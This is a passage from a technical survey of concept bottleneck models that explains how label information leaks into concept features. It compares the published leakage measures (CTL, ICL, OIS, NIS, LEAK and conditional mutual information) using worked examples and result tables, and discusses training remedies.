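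Srivastava and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC). It is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\text{number of non-zero weights in } W_f}{\text{number of classes}}$$

They recommend comparing bottlenecks at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to inspect. They reach that number by penalising the size of the weights during training and then removing the smallest weights.

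Reading only the five largest contributions can miss much of what determines an answer in an ordinary bottleneck, which doesn't limit how many concepts contribute. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of LF-CBM's decisions changed, as did 81% and 98% of the decisions in two other bottlenecks without a limit.

The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5 for random concepts, LF-CBM, and VLG-CBM, the bottleneck that Srivastava and colleagues built with labels from Grounding DINO.

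| Images and backbone | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes), CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| Birds (200 species), CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

The limit does hurt random concepts, as intended, but in the last row they still beat LF-CBM by 15 points. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to tell these 200 species apart. Its features are arranged by species, so training can find a handful of the 512 random directions that suit each one. With CLIP, which had no such training on the birds, random concepts reach only 25%. A low NEC therefore limits how many numbers the classifier can combine without limiting how much information each one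 carries about the class.

### Swapping the words

VLG-CBM reaches 75.79% accuracy on the birds, less than one point below the 76.70% of the same backbone without a bottleneck. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested whether the concepts were responsible for this accuracy. They replaced every concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and retrained the model with the same procedure. It still came close to the backbone's accuracy, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

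Meaningless concepts can work as well as meaningful ones because of how VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model first lists concepts for each species, and Grounding DINO then searches each photograph only for concepts on the list for that photograph's species. If "bird pizza" is on only one species' list, only photographs of that species can receive the label, so a concept layer trained to predict "bird pizza" learns to recognise the species. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to a concept that points along $(1, -1)$ itself, so a single weight is enough and limiting the number of concepts cannot expose it. These features are output detectors, even though the concept layer was never trained directly on the species labels.

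De Santis and colleagues measured sparsity with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), a variant of NEC. NCC is the fewest concepts needed to cover a set share of the total absolute contribution to a class's score, averaged over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 4.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the share is 95%, the first three are enough, because they sum to 5.8 and the target is 5.7. NEC would count all five. The difference matters when there are few classes. With three classes, a model with an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total, while a model with a low NCC can have a large vocabulary as long as each decision relies mainly on a few concepts.

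The repair for VLG-CBM is to search every photograph for every concept. This substantially lowered accuracy for both real and random concepts, though real ones had a slight advantage when few were allowed. At an NCC of 5, the repaired model reached 69.12% with real concepts. De Santis and colleagues' own bottleneck takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder fitted to the backbone and uses GPT-4.1 to label the images. It reached 73.70% and clearly beat its random-word version, but that advantage mostly disappeared from about ten concepts per decision upwards. De Santis and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it, since random words still do much better than chance.

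Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM was the only tested method that largely avoided leakage on one dataset, where it also predicted the labels poorly. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, its leakage score was 92%.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the concept words and swapped parts between models instead. They trained several bottlenecks separately on the same concepts, then connected the concept encoder of one to the classifier of another. The combination should still work if "red wing" means the same thing in both models, but fail if each has developed its own code. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, models with weak concept supervision were almost perfect when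 intact but dropped to chance after the swap. On the birds, with full supervision, joint models lost only 0.49 points on average.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez add a test that shuffles which concept goes to which input of the classifier. If accuracy doesn't drop, the classifier isn't using which concepts are active, and may only be counting how many are.

The exchange test would catch random concepts if each model used different random directions, but two models that shared the same ones would pass. Shared annotations can have a similar effect. The bird models all learned from the species-wide labels of Koh and colleagues, so encoders that recognise the species and predict its usual attributes would agree almost perfectly, and their parts would be interchangeable.

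## How can hidden label information in a concept be measured?

Swapping parts between models can expose a private code, but it doesn't measure how much label information a particular feature carries. Papers on bottlenecks usually report concept accuracy, which only measures how often scores fall on the right side of a threshold, so it can be perfect even in a model that leaks heavily.

Parisini and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of models that had almost the same concept accuracy and label accuracy. They gave each model's final stage the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a separate final stage trained on true concepts from the start. The shortfall is their intervention score:

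$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{trained on true concepts}} - A_{\text{model's own, given true concepts}}$$

A large shortfall means that the model's final stage had learned to rely on something that the true values lack.

| Synthetic data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, three concepts | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Numbers, three concepts | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
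| Images of flat shapes | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Images of flat shapes | Logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Images of 3D shapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Images of 3D shapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

A logit model passes on its raw scores without squashing them into the range from 0 to 1. In the last pair, both models scored 1.000 on concept accuracy and on concept AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. But one model's final stage fell 67 points short when given the true concepts as input.

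The species-wide concept labels on the bird photographs cause a second problem. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of pairs of image and concept, or about 84% when the comparison was restricted to the annotators' most confident judgements. A detector that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the species-wide labels, while a species detector could score 100%. The joint model of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, since only one crowdworker labelled each photograph, but 97% accuracy on these labels is better evidence that the model recognises species than that it detects features such as wings.

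### Counting the excess in bits

The most direct way to measure leakage is to count the extra bits, as in the earlier example where the label is "concept 1 OR concept 2" and each concept is a fair coin. The label is positive three times out of four, so its uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H(y) = -\tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

The label is certain when concept 1 is present, but has one bit of uncertainty when it is absent, because the label then depends on the other coin. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so the true concept carries $0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311$ bits about the label. A feature that copies the label carries all 0.811 bits, which is an excess of 0.5 bits.

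Parisini and colleagues turn this excess into a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) by dividing it by the label's entropy:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{H(y)}, \qquad \Delta_i = I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)$$

A negative excess counts as zero. For the copy, the score is $0.5 / 0.811 = 0.616$. The division lets researchers compare tasks with different amounts of label uncertainty, but the highest possible score still depends on how much the true concept reveals about the label. A concept unrelated to the label can score up to 1. For concept 1 the maximum is 0.616, because a feature can carry at most 0.811 bits about this label and the true concept accounts for 0.311. In the biopsy example, where the true grade supplies 0.53 of one bit, a grade score that fully reveals the treatment would get only 0.47 on this measure.

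A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, so it can hide a severe case. If one concept out of 112 collapsed into the label as above and the others had no leakage, the average would be 0.0055. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage is uneven across concepts, and recommend checking the individual scores before correcting a concept by hand.

Their second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two features reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

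$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j), \qquad R(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $R$ is the information two quantities share, scaled by their entropies, and a negative difference again counts as zero. The two coins share no information. If both features copy the label, they are identical, and the score is 1. If only the first copies the label and the second is accurate, they share 0.311 bits, and the score is about 0.35. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both scores but divides the whole ICL difference by the entropies of the predicted concepts, so ICL values from the two papers can differ even for the same model.

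Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one score is clearly higher and the other is about equal. If one score is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

Both scores compare amounts of information, so they can miss features that detect the wrong concepts. Suppose the feature named "concept 1" perfectly detects concept 2, and the feature named "concept 2" perfectly detects concept 1. Each feature then carries 0.311 bits about the label, as much as the concept it is named after, and the two features are as independent as the coins. CTL and ICL are both zero, although both names are wrong. Concept accuracy would reveal the swap, since each feature would be right only half the time, so the leakage scores have to be read alongside accuracy.

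### What the full set of concepts leaves unexplained

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage differently, as the information about the label that the features add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the OR task, this measure is always zero because the two true concepts determine the label ($H(y \mid c) = 0$). Even a model whose features have both collapsed into the label passes. If we remove concept 2 from the set, the measure rises to 0.5 bits, because the same copy of the label adds that much to what concept 1 reveals.

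These two measures suit different questions. Someone who reads the feature "concept 1" wants to know whether it carries more information than concept 1 does. In the OR task, only the per-concept comparison of Parisini and colleagues detects this problem. The conditional measure tests whether the model uses anything outside its named concepts. It is also uninformative for the bird photographs with species-wide labels, because each species has its own combination of attributes, so the full set already identifies the species.

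Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies by training two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the features. They approximate each entropy by the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If the second classifier overfits and does worse than the first, the estimated leakage is negative, even though the true value can't be.

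Tests of the measure used synthetic data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, in datasets of 500 to 10,000 examples with 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally fell as the built-in leakage did, but they depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests gave estimates that were often negative and sometimes barely changed with the amount of leakage. In a preliminary test on jointly trained bottlenecks, also with synthetic data, the estimates fell as $\lambda$ rose, as they should.

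Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing by $I(x; y \mid c)$, the most information about the label that the input could add to the true concepts. The measure would then range from 0 to 1, except when the concept set is complete, because both quantities are then zero and the ratio is undefined.

### The older impurity scores

Before these measures, researchers mostly checked whether a concept's scores contained information about other concepts. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained two bottleneck models, one with squashed scores and one with raw scores, on three independent concepts. The models had the same concept and label accuracy, but one model's concept scores were much more strongly correlated with each other than the other's.

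Their oracle impurity score (OIS) starts from a table $\pi$. Its entry $\pi_{ij}$ is the AUROC that a small network reaches when it predicts true concept $j$ from feature $i$. A second table does the same with the true concepts in place of the features, and the score measures the distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\big\|_F$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the OR task, a true concept predicts itself with an AUROC of 1 and the other concept with 0.5, while a copy of the label predicts either concept with 0.75. All four entries are off by 0.25, so the OIS is 0.5. Two of these errors arise because the features predict the other concept too well, but the other two arise because they predict their own concept too poorly, which is poor concept learning and not leakage.

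The OIS doesn't use the label, which is a serious gap for testing whether a concept is an output detector. It also requires training a separate network for each ordered pair of concepts, or 12,432 networks for 112 concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the score varied so much between repeated evaluations that it often couldn't distinguish models with very different leakage. They also found that hard bottlenecks had scores clearly above zero, similar to those for leaky soft ones.

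The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same 2023 paper, measures information spread over several features. For each concept, it excludes the features whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold (the niche) and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. The score is the AUROC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means that the remaining features contain no information about the concepts.

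In the OR task with two copies of the label, each copy has a correlation of 0.58 with each concept. Thresholds below 0.58 leave nothing outside the niche and give a score of 0.5, while higher thresholds leave both copies outside and give 0.75. The average is 0.61, only slightly above 0.5, even though both features have stopped representing their concepts. The NIS also has no baseline from the true concepts. If two concepts are naturally correlated, each partly predicts the other, so even perfect features will score above 0.5. Parisini and colleagues found high values for hard bottlenecks on every dataset they tried. In the pairs of models above, the NIS tended to be lower for the model that leaked more.

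Both scores also miss features that rely on the wrong part of an image. Raman and colleagues computed the scores for models that had this problem to different degrees, and both scores indicated no impure concepts in any model. This happens because the scores only compare predictions with true concepts on ordinary examples, where the wrong region may predict the concept perfectly. Researchers still use the scores, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

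### Starting from the least relevant concepts

If a concept has almost nothing to do with the label, its feature should be almost useless for predicting the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* builds a score called LEAK on this idea. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then trains two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first $\ell$ concepts, one with the true values and one with the model's features, and records how much better the second one does:

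$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{features}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell), \qquad \mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0)$$

$F_1$ measures classification quality by balancing missed cases against false alarms, with 1 as the best value. The constant $Z$ is 1 minus the average $F_1$ of the true concepts, which is the largest average gap possible. If the first feature copies the label, the classifier that uses the features is perfect at every step, so LEAK is exactly 1. That is easier to interpret than a CTL of 0.616 for the same collapse. But LEAK describes the whole bottleneck and can't identify the feature responsible, and its linear classifiers may miss information that a more flexible final stage could use.

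The table applies all of these measures to the OR task, assuming that each is estimated perfectly.

| Measure | Both features accurate | Both features copy the label | Features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0 | 0.616 | 0 |
| ICL | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $I(y; \hat c \mid c)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OIS | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| NIS (0.5 is clean) | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| LEAK | 0 | 1 | 0 |

So the same collapsed model can have a leakage of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which paper's measure one uses. A leakage score means little unless the measure is named, and a threshold chosen for one measure can't be used for another.

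No measure in the table can correct for faulty concept labels. With the species-wide bird labels, the features of a perfect species detector are identical to the "true" concepts, so CTL, ICL, OIS, LEAK and the conditional measure are all zero.

Saralajew and colleagues avoid this by using annotations of individual photographs as the reference. The best classifier they trained on those annotations identified the species in 37.5% of test photographs. They could recover the species 72% of the time from the concept scores of a model with a standard image network. They don't treat the whole gap as leakage, because the annotations are noisy and a graded score may contain real visual evidence that a yes-or-no annotation leaves out. The gap is still large, and they would have missed it if they had used the species-wide labels.

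### Do the scores predict what a correction will do?

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores against $S_{\text{int}}$, the shortfall that appears when the final stage receives true concepts. They trained soft and logit bottlenecks with many values of $\lambda$ on each dataset and correlated each score with this shortfall.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
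| Numbers, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL has the highest correlation on seven of the eight datasets and is the only score whose correlation is statistically significant on all eight. ICL's correlation is significant on five and OIS's on three. The ranking is convincing, but CTL's predictions are far from exact. On the skin lesions, the only medical data in the comparison, its correlation of 0.49 means it accounts for about a quarter of the variation between models. Some of the agreement may also come from $\lambda$, since weak concept supervision raises both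 leakage and the shortfall. A fairer test for someone choosing between finished models would compare models with the same $\lambda$.

A model's performance when given true concepts is also an imperfect benchmark for leakage scores. Parisini and colleagues point out that poor performance proves the model has leaked, but good performance does not rule leakage out. A score that correctly detected leakage in a model that performs well would therefore be rated lower in the table.

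### A near-zero score from a model that skips its concepts

All of these scores examine the concept features, so they can't detect label information that bypasses them. *Measuring What Matters* gives a clear example, using a synthetic benchmark in which models sort pictures of robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, by their body parts. The researchers choose the rule that links body parts to type, so they know exactly which concepts determine the label.

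One version uses a deliberately incomplete concept set. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the models learn only six specific foot shapes. In the test set, 40% of the robots have another foot shape, so all of their foot concepts are false and the bottleneck can't represent whether their feet are pointy or flat. The researchers measured leakage in four architectures trained on this concept set.

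Another test needs no estimate of information. It replaces a model's concept outputs with the model's own yes-or-no answers, as if a person had looked at the concepts and agreed with all of them. If accuracy drops, the model was using something other than those answers. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots whose concepts a person would have been asked to check.

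| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change with the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based model has by far the least leakage as measured by CTL and ICL. It encodes the image once and uses that encoding both to detect the concepts and, separately, to predict the label. Until someone corrects a concept, the model predicts the label directly from the image. With this residual channel, the model gains little in training from hiding label information in the concept features. The features can therefore have almost no leakage and also almost no effect on the decision. The model's accuracy falls by six points when it has to predict the label from its own concept predictions.

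In the standard bottleneck, by contrast, the scores contain some extra label information, but the final stage doesn't use it because it was trained on true concept labels. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no values therefore changes nothing. A leakage score thus measures what a feature contains, not whether the model uses it. Belinkov describes the same limitation for probes.

The leakage scores in the table come from a single training run, so the order of the two middle rows means little. The energy-based model's score is about thirty times lower than the standard bottleneck's because of the model's design. We can use a leakage score to judge a decision only if the decision passes through the features being scored.

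### Concepts that are vectors

The concept embedding model in the table makes measurement even harder because it represents each concept by more than one number. For every input, it computes a vector for the concept's presence, $\hat c_i^+$, another for its absence, $\hat c_i^-$, and a probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. The final stage receives $\hat c_i^{\,w}$, a mixture of the two vectors weighted by that probability. At a probability of 0.8, for example, the mixture is 80% presence vector and 20% absence vector.

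A person sees only the probabilities, but Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct such a model's predictions on the bird photographs from them, and traced the missing species information to the vectors. Scoring the probabilities can be misleading. Parisini and colleagues found that as concept supervision gets stronger, CTL and ICL on the probabilities fall while the vectors carry more information about other concepts.

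Applying CTL directly to the vectors is statistically difficult. In the OR task, we could count bits exactly because each quantity had only two values. For continuous scores, researchers have to estimate mutual information from a sample. Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbours. A few thousand examples lie close together in one dimension, but in 16 dimensions, the size of the vectors in their experiments, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, and the estimate has a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. CTL subtracts the information in a yes-or-no concept from the information in the feature. If the feature is a vector, the two estimates have different biases, so the difference could reflect the number of dimensions instead of leakage.

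Their solution is to drop the subtraction and report only the normalised information in the vectors, averaged over the $k$ concepts:

$$\tilde I^{(CT)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{I(\hat c_i^{\,w}; y)}{H(y)}$$

This allows comparisons between models whose vectors have the same size, but a vector can now score above zero without any leakage. In the OR task, a vector that encoded only concept 1 would score $0.311/0.811 = 0.38$, so the score alone can't show how much information has leaked.

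The comparisons are still informative. Across concept embedding models, label accuracy rose and fell with $\tilde I^{(CT)}$ and had no clear relation to concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on the bird photographs, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged. They conclude that the models' accuracy comes from label information in the vectors, regardless of what the concepts are.

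Parisini and colleagues found a further form of leakage, "alignment leakage", in models that are given corrections during training. Each concept has two vectors, and a correction selects the one that matches the truth. A model can therefore improve its results after corrections by storing more label information in the matching vector than in the other. To measure this, they subtract the label information in the non-matching vectors from that in the matching ones, which is safe here because both sets of vectors have the same dimension. They found alignment leakage on the bird photographs and on one of the synthetic datasets, but not on the skin lesions or on either set of shape images. Where it occurs, it partly explains good results after a correction.

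Makonnen and colleagues' classifiers could also take vectors as input, which would avoid relying on distances between neighbours. But the result would then depend on how well the classifier extracts the information, and a weak classifier would make a leaky model appear free of leakage.

### Faithful explanations made of output detectors

Another group of methods explains a network that has no bottleneck. They search its activations for directions that seem to represent concepts and give each direction an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call such an explanation faithful if someone could calculate the network's output from it. Their measure, SURF, does this calculation in the simplest way, by multiplying each concept's value by its stated importance and adding up:

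$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(h)$$

Here $p_{i,k}(h)$ is the value of concept $k$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF then compares the result with the network's real output for every class, in both raw scores and probabilities. The probability error runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for no overlap.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. An ideal measure would give a perfect explanation the best score and a random one the worst. One of the older measures first trains a decoder, a small network with about a million parameters, to turn the concepts back into activations. In one version, the result matched the original network's top answer 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 98% of the time for the random one. A trained decoder can therefore make a random explanation look informative,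 as it can with random concepts in a bottleneck. The other older measure ignores how important the explanation says each concept is, so it still gave a perfect score after the researchers randomised those importances.

Agreement on the top answer was also a poor test. With the right concepts but random importances, SURF's simple sum still matched the network's top class 97.5% of the time, but the error in the probabilities was 0.86. The same pattern appeared when Kumar and Ahuja evaluated seven published methods on photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. A method called ICE matched the top answer for 98.9% of the images but had a probability error of 0.63. Sparse autoencoders did best, with 99.2% and 0.20, but even their listed concepts and importances did not fully account for the network's output.

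For bottlenecks, SURF checks whether the displayed concepts account for the decision, which leakage scores don't do. Such checks seem necessary even for models with built-in explanations, although Kumar and Ahuja disagree, because the concept embedding and energy-based models can both reach their answers through information that the visible concept values don't contain.

Faithfulness does not make the names right, though. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's own test shows why. It takes the weights $f_i$ that the last layer uses for class $i$, treats their direction $v_i = f_i / \|f_i\|$ as a concept, and uses their length as its importance:

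$$y_i = f_i \cdot h = \|f_i\|\,(v_i \cdot h)$$

The explanation for "crow" then contains only one concept, which is the network's own score for "crow" divided by a constant. SURF correctly finds no error, but it would also find none if someone labelled that concept "black wings".

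## Which training choices push concepts toward the answer, and which remedies work?

Leakage scores detect label information after training has put it into a concept feature. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes this leakage to the usual training loss, which rewards a feature for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else.

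In statistical language, training makes a feature sufficient for its concept without making it minimal. To see the difference, we can split the information that a feature carries about the input:

$$I(\hat c_i; x) = I(\hat c_i; c_i) + I(\hat c_i; x \mid c_i)$$

The first term on the right is the feature's information about the concept, and the second is all its other information. A sufficient feature has the highest possible first term. A minimal sufficient feature also has a second term of zero. The concept loss raises the first term but barely constrains the second, so in the worst case a feature could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

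That worst case needs a feature made of many numbers. A single score is more constrained, because moving it away from the concept's true value increases the concept loss, though sometimes only slightly. If a concept is present, raw scores of 4 and 8 (before squashing into the range from 0 to 1) have concept losses of 0.018 and 0.0003. A model that passes on its raw scores can therefore use the whole range between 4 and 8 while barely changing the concept loss.

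### How the joint loss separates two identical grades

The label loss gives training a reason to use this freedom. Let $z$ be the raw grade score of a tumour and $\hat c$ the squashed one, and let the final stage give chemotherapy a probability $\hat y$ by squashing $w\hat c + b$. With logarithmic losses, the slope of the joint loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = w\,\hat c\,(1-\hat c)\,(\hat y - y) + \lambda\,(\hat c - c)$$

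The first part comes from the label and the second from the concept. Each training step moves $z$ against the slope, so a negative slope raises the score.

Take two patients with high-grade tumours, only one of whom needs chemotherapy. Both start with a grade score of 0.9, and the final stage ($w = 4$, $b = -3.6$) gives both a 50% chance of needing chemotherapy. At $\lambda = 1$, the slopes are:

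| Patient | Label part | Concept part | Sum | Grade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs chemotherapy | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.28 | rises |
| Does not need it | +0.18 | −0.10 | +0.08 | falls |

The two patients have the same grades, so the concept part is the same for both. The label part pushes their encodings apart, and the encoder can separate them as long as something in the biopsy image distinguishes the patients.

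If the final stage doesn't change, the second patient's score settles where the two parts cancel. For $\lambda = 1$ the score is 0.73, which still counts as a correct "high grade", and for $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 0.07, which is wrong. Above a $\lambda$ of about 2.4, the concept part always outweighs the other and the score rises towards 1.

If the final stage receives the raw score $z$ instead, the label part becomes $w(\hat y - y)$. It no longer has the factor $\hat c(1-\hat c)$, which made it fade as $\hat c$ approached 1, but the concept part still fades. The second patient's raw score then has a stopping point at every $\lambda$, while the first patient's keeps rising, so no amount of concept supervision closes the gap between them.

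### Stronger supervision and independent training

Parisini and colleagues found both patterns when they trained soft and logit bottlenecks at different values of $\lambda$. Both kinds leaked heavily when $\lambda$ was low. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but it levelled off above zero. It levelled off higher in logit models than in soft ones on every dataset, and raising $\lambda$ helped logit models less.

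Raising $\lambda$ further eventually does harm. On the synthetic numbers, only three of five training runs reached 90% label accuracy at each of $\lambda = 10$, 20 and 50. In soft models of the 3D shapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend using the leakage scores to find the range of $\lambda$ with the least leakage, which differs between kinds of model.

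Independent training completely removes the part of the slope that comes from the label, and its final stage never learns to use hidden information. How much accuracy it loses depends on the task. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares the options on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 annotated attributes.

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
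| No concepts | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| Soft values, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Soft values, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Hard values, joint training | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Hard values, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% |

With soft values, independent training lowers accuracy by about seven points on the birds, two on the animals, and half a point on a third dataset, aPY. These drops are comparable only within one study, because training recipes differ so much. Havasi and colleagues, for example, got 79.5% on the birds with a hard model.

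Independent training does nothing about faulty concept labels, such as the species-wide ones on the birds.

### Hard values, and what they carry together

Leakage in logit models is an example of a wider problem, in which a feature can carry more information than its concept needs. Rounding each score to yes or no removes the excess capacity from each feature, but not from the set of features. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes 7.6 bits, so eight yes-or-no values are enough, and the bird bottleneck has 112. If the encoder is trained on the label loss, it can learn to encode the species by flipping a few concepts per photograph. Rounding therefore offers real protection only when combined with independent training, which keeps the label loss from affecting the encoder.

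Hard values accumulate information even without label loss. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with randomly defined concepts, the final stage had to tell odd digits from even ones, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

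One random concept barely predicts the answer, but five together predict it correctly 72% of the time, so checking the concepts one by one would find little wrong with any of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with hard values than with soft ones, but the table shows the reverse.

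Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method that makes the features uncorrelated during training. They used the digits 1 to 6, with the label "less than 4", aligned two features with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left out the concept "is a 3". They could still predict all three concepts from any of the features. One reason is that a quantity can completely determine another even when the two are uncorrelated. If $t$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $t^2$ is zero, although $t$ determines $t^2$. The other reason is that the method checks a single summary value per concept, while the final stage receives a richer representation.

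### Concept embedding models give each concept more room

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) took the opposite approach and gave each concept a vector, to keep accuracy high when the concept set is incomplete. One existing option was to add unnamed features to the bottleneck, but these aren't tied to any concept, whereas a vector for "red wing" must at least be useful for predicting "red wing".

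That requirement applies only to the displayed probability. No term in the loss limits what other information reaches the final stage through the mixture of presence and absence vectors. The sufficiency gap is widest here, and Parisini and colleagues found label information in the vectors at every setting they tried. Whenever a setting made the vectors better at predicting their own concepts, it also added information about the other concepts.

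Almudévar and colleagues compared how much several models' features reveal about properties that influence the label but that no concept covers. Their measure is the share of the total uncertainty about such a property that the features remove for someone who already knows the concepts. On MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm, the share was 43% for concept embedding models, 28% for an ordinary joint bottleneck, and 35% for a network with no concepts. On the 3D shapes, however, the embedding model revealed slightly less than the ordinary bottleneck (16% against 18%).

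Alignment leakage comes from training with interventions. To make their models respond to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use RandInt, which gives each predicted probability a chance $p_{\text{int}}$ of being replaced by the concept's true value during training. This changes which vector the label loss updates.

Suppose "red wing" is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The mixture is then 90% presence vector and 10% absence vector, and the two receive feedback from the label in those proportions. If RandInt replaces the probability with 1, the presence vector receives all the feedback. At $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, the absence vector's average share drops to 7.5%. If strong concept supervision has raised the probability to 0.99 and $p_{\text{int}}$ is 0.75, the share is 0.25%.

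So training puts label information mostly into the vector that matches the truth, and very little into the other. Consistent with this, Parisini and colleagues measured the most alignment leakage when $\lambda$ and $p_{\text{int}}$ were both high.

### Penalising everything except the concept

The remedy that Almudévar and colleagues propose goes straight to the gap. Their minimal concept bottleneck models penalise the second term in the split above, the information that a feature carries beyond its concept. The encoder produces a mean $\mu_i(x)$ for each feature and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a bell curve $p(z_i \mid x)$. The loss compares this curve with a target curve $q(z_i \mid c_i)$ that depends only on the true concept:

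$$L_Y + \lambda L_C + \gamma \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_i \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_i \mid c_i)\big)$$

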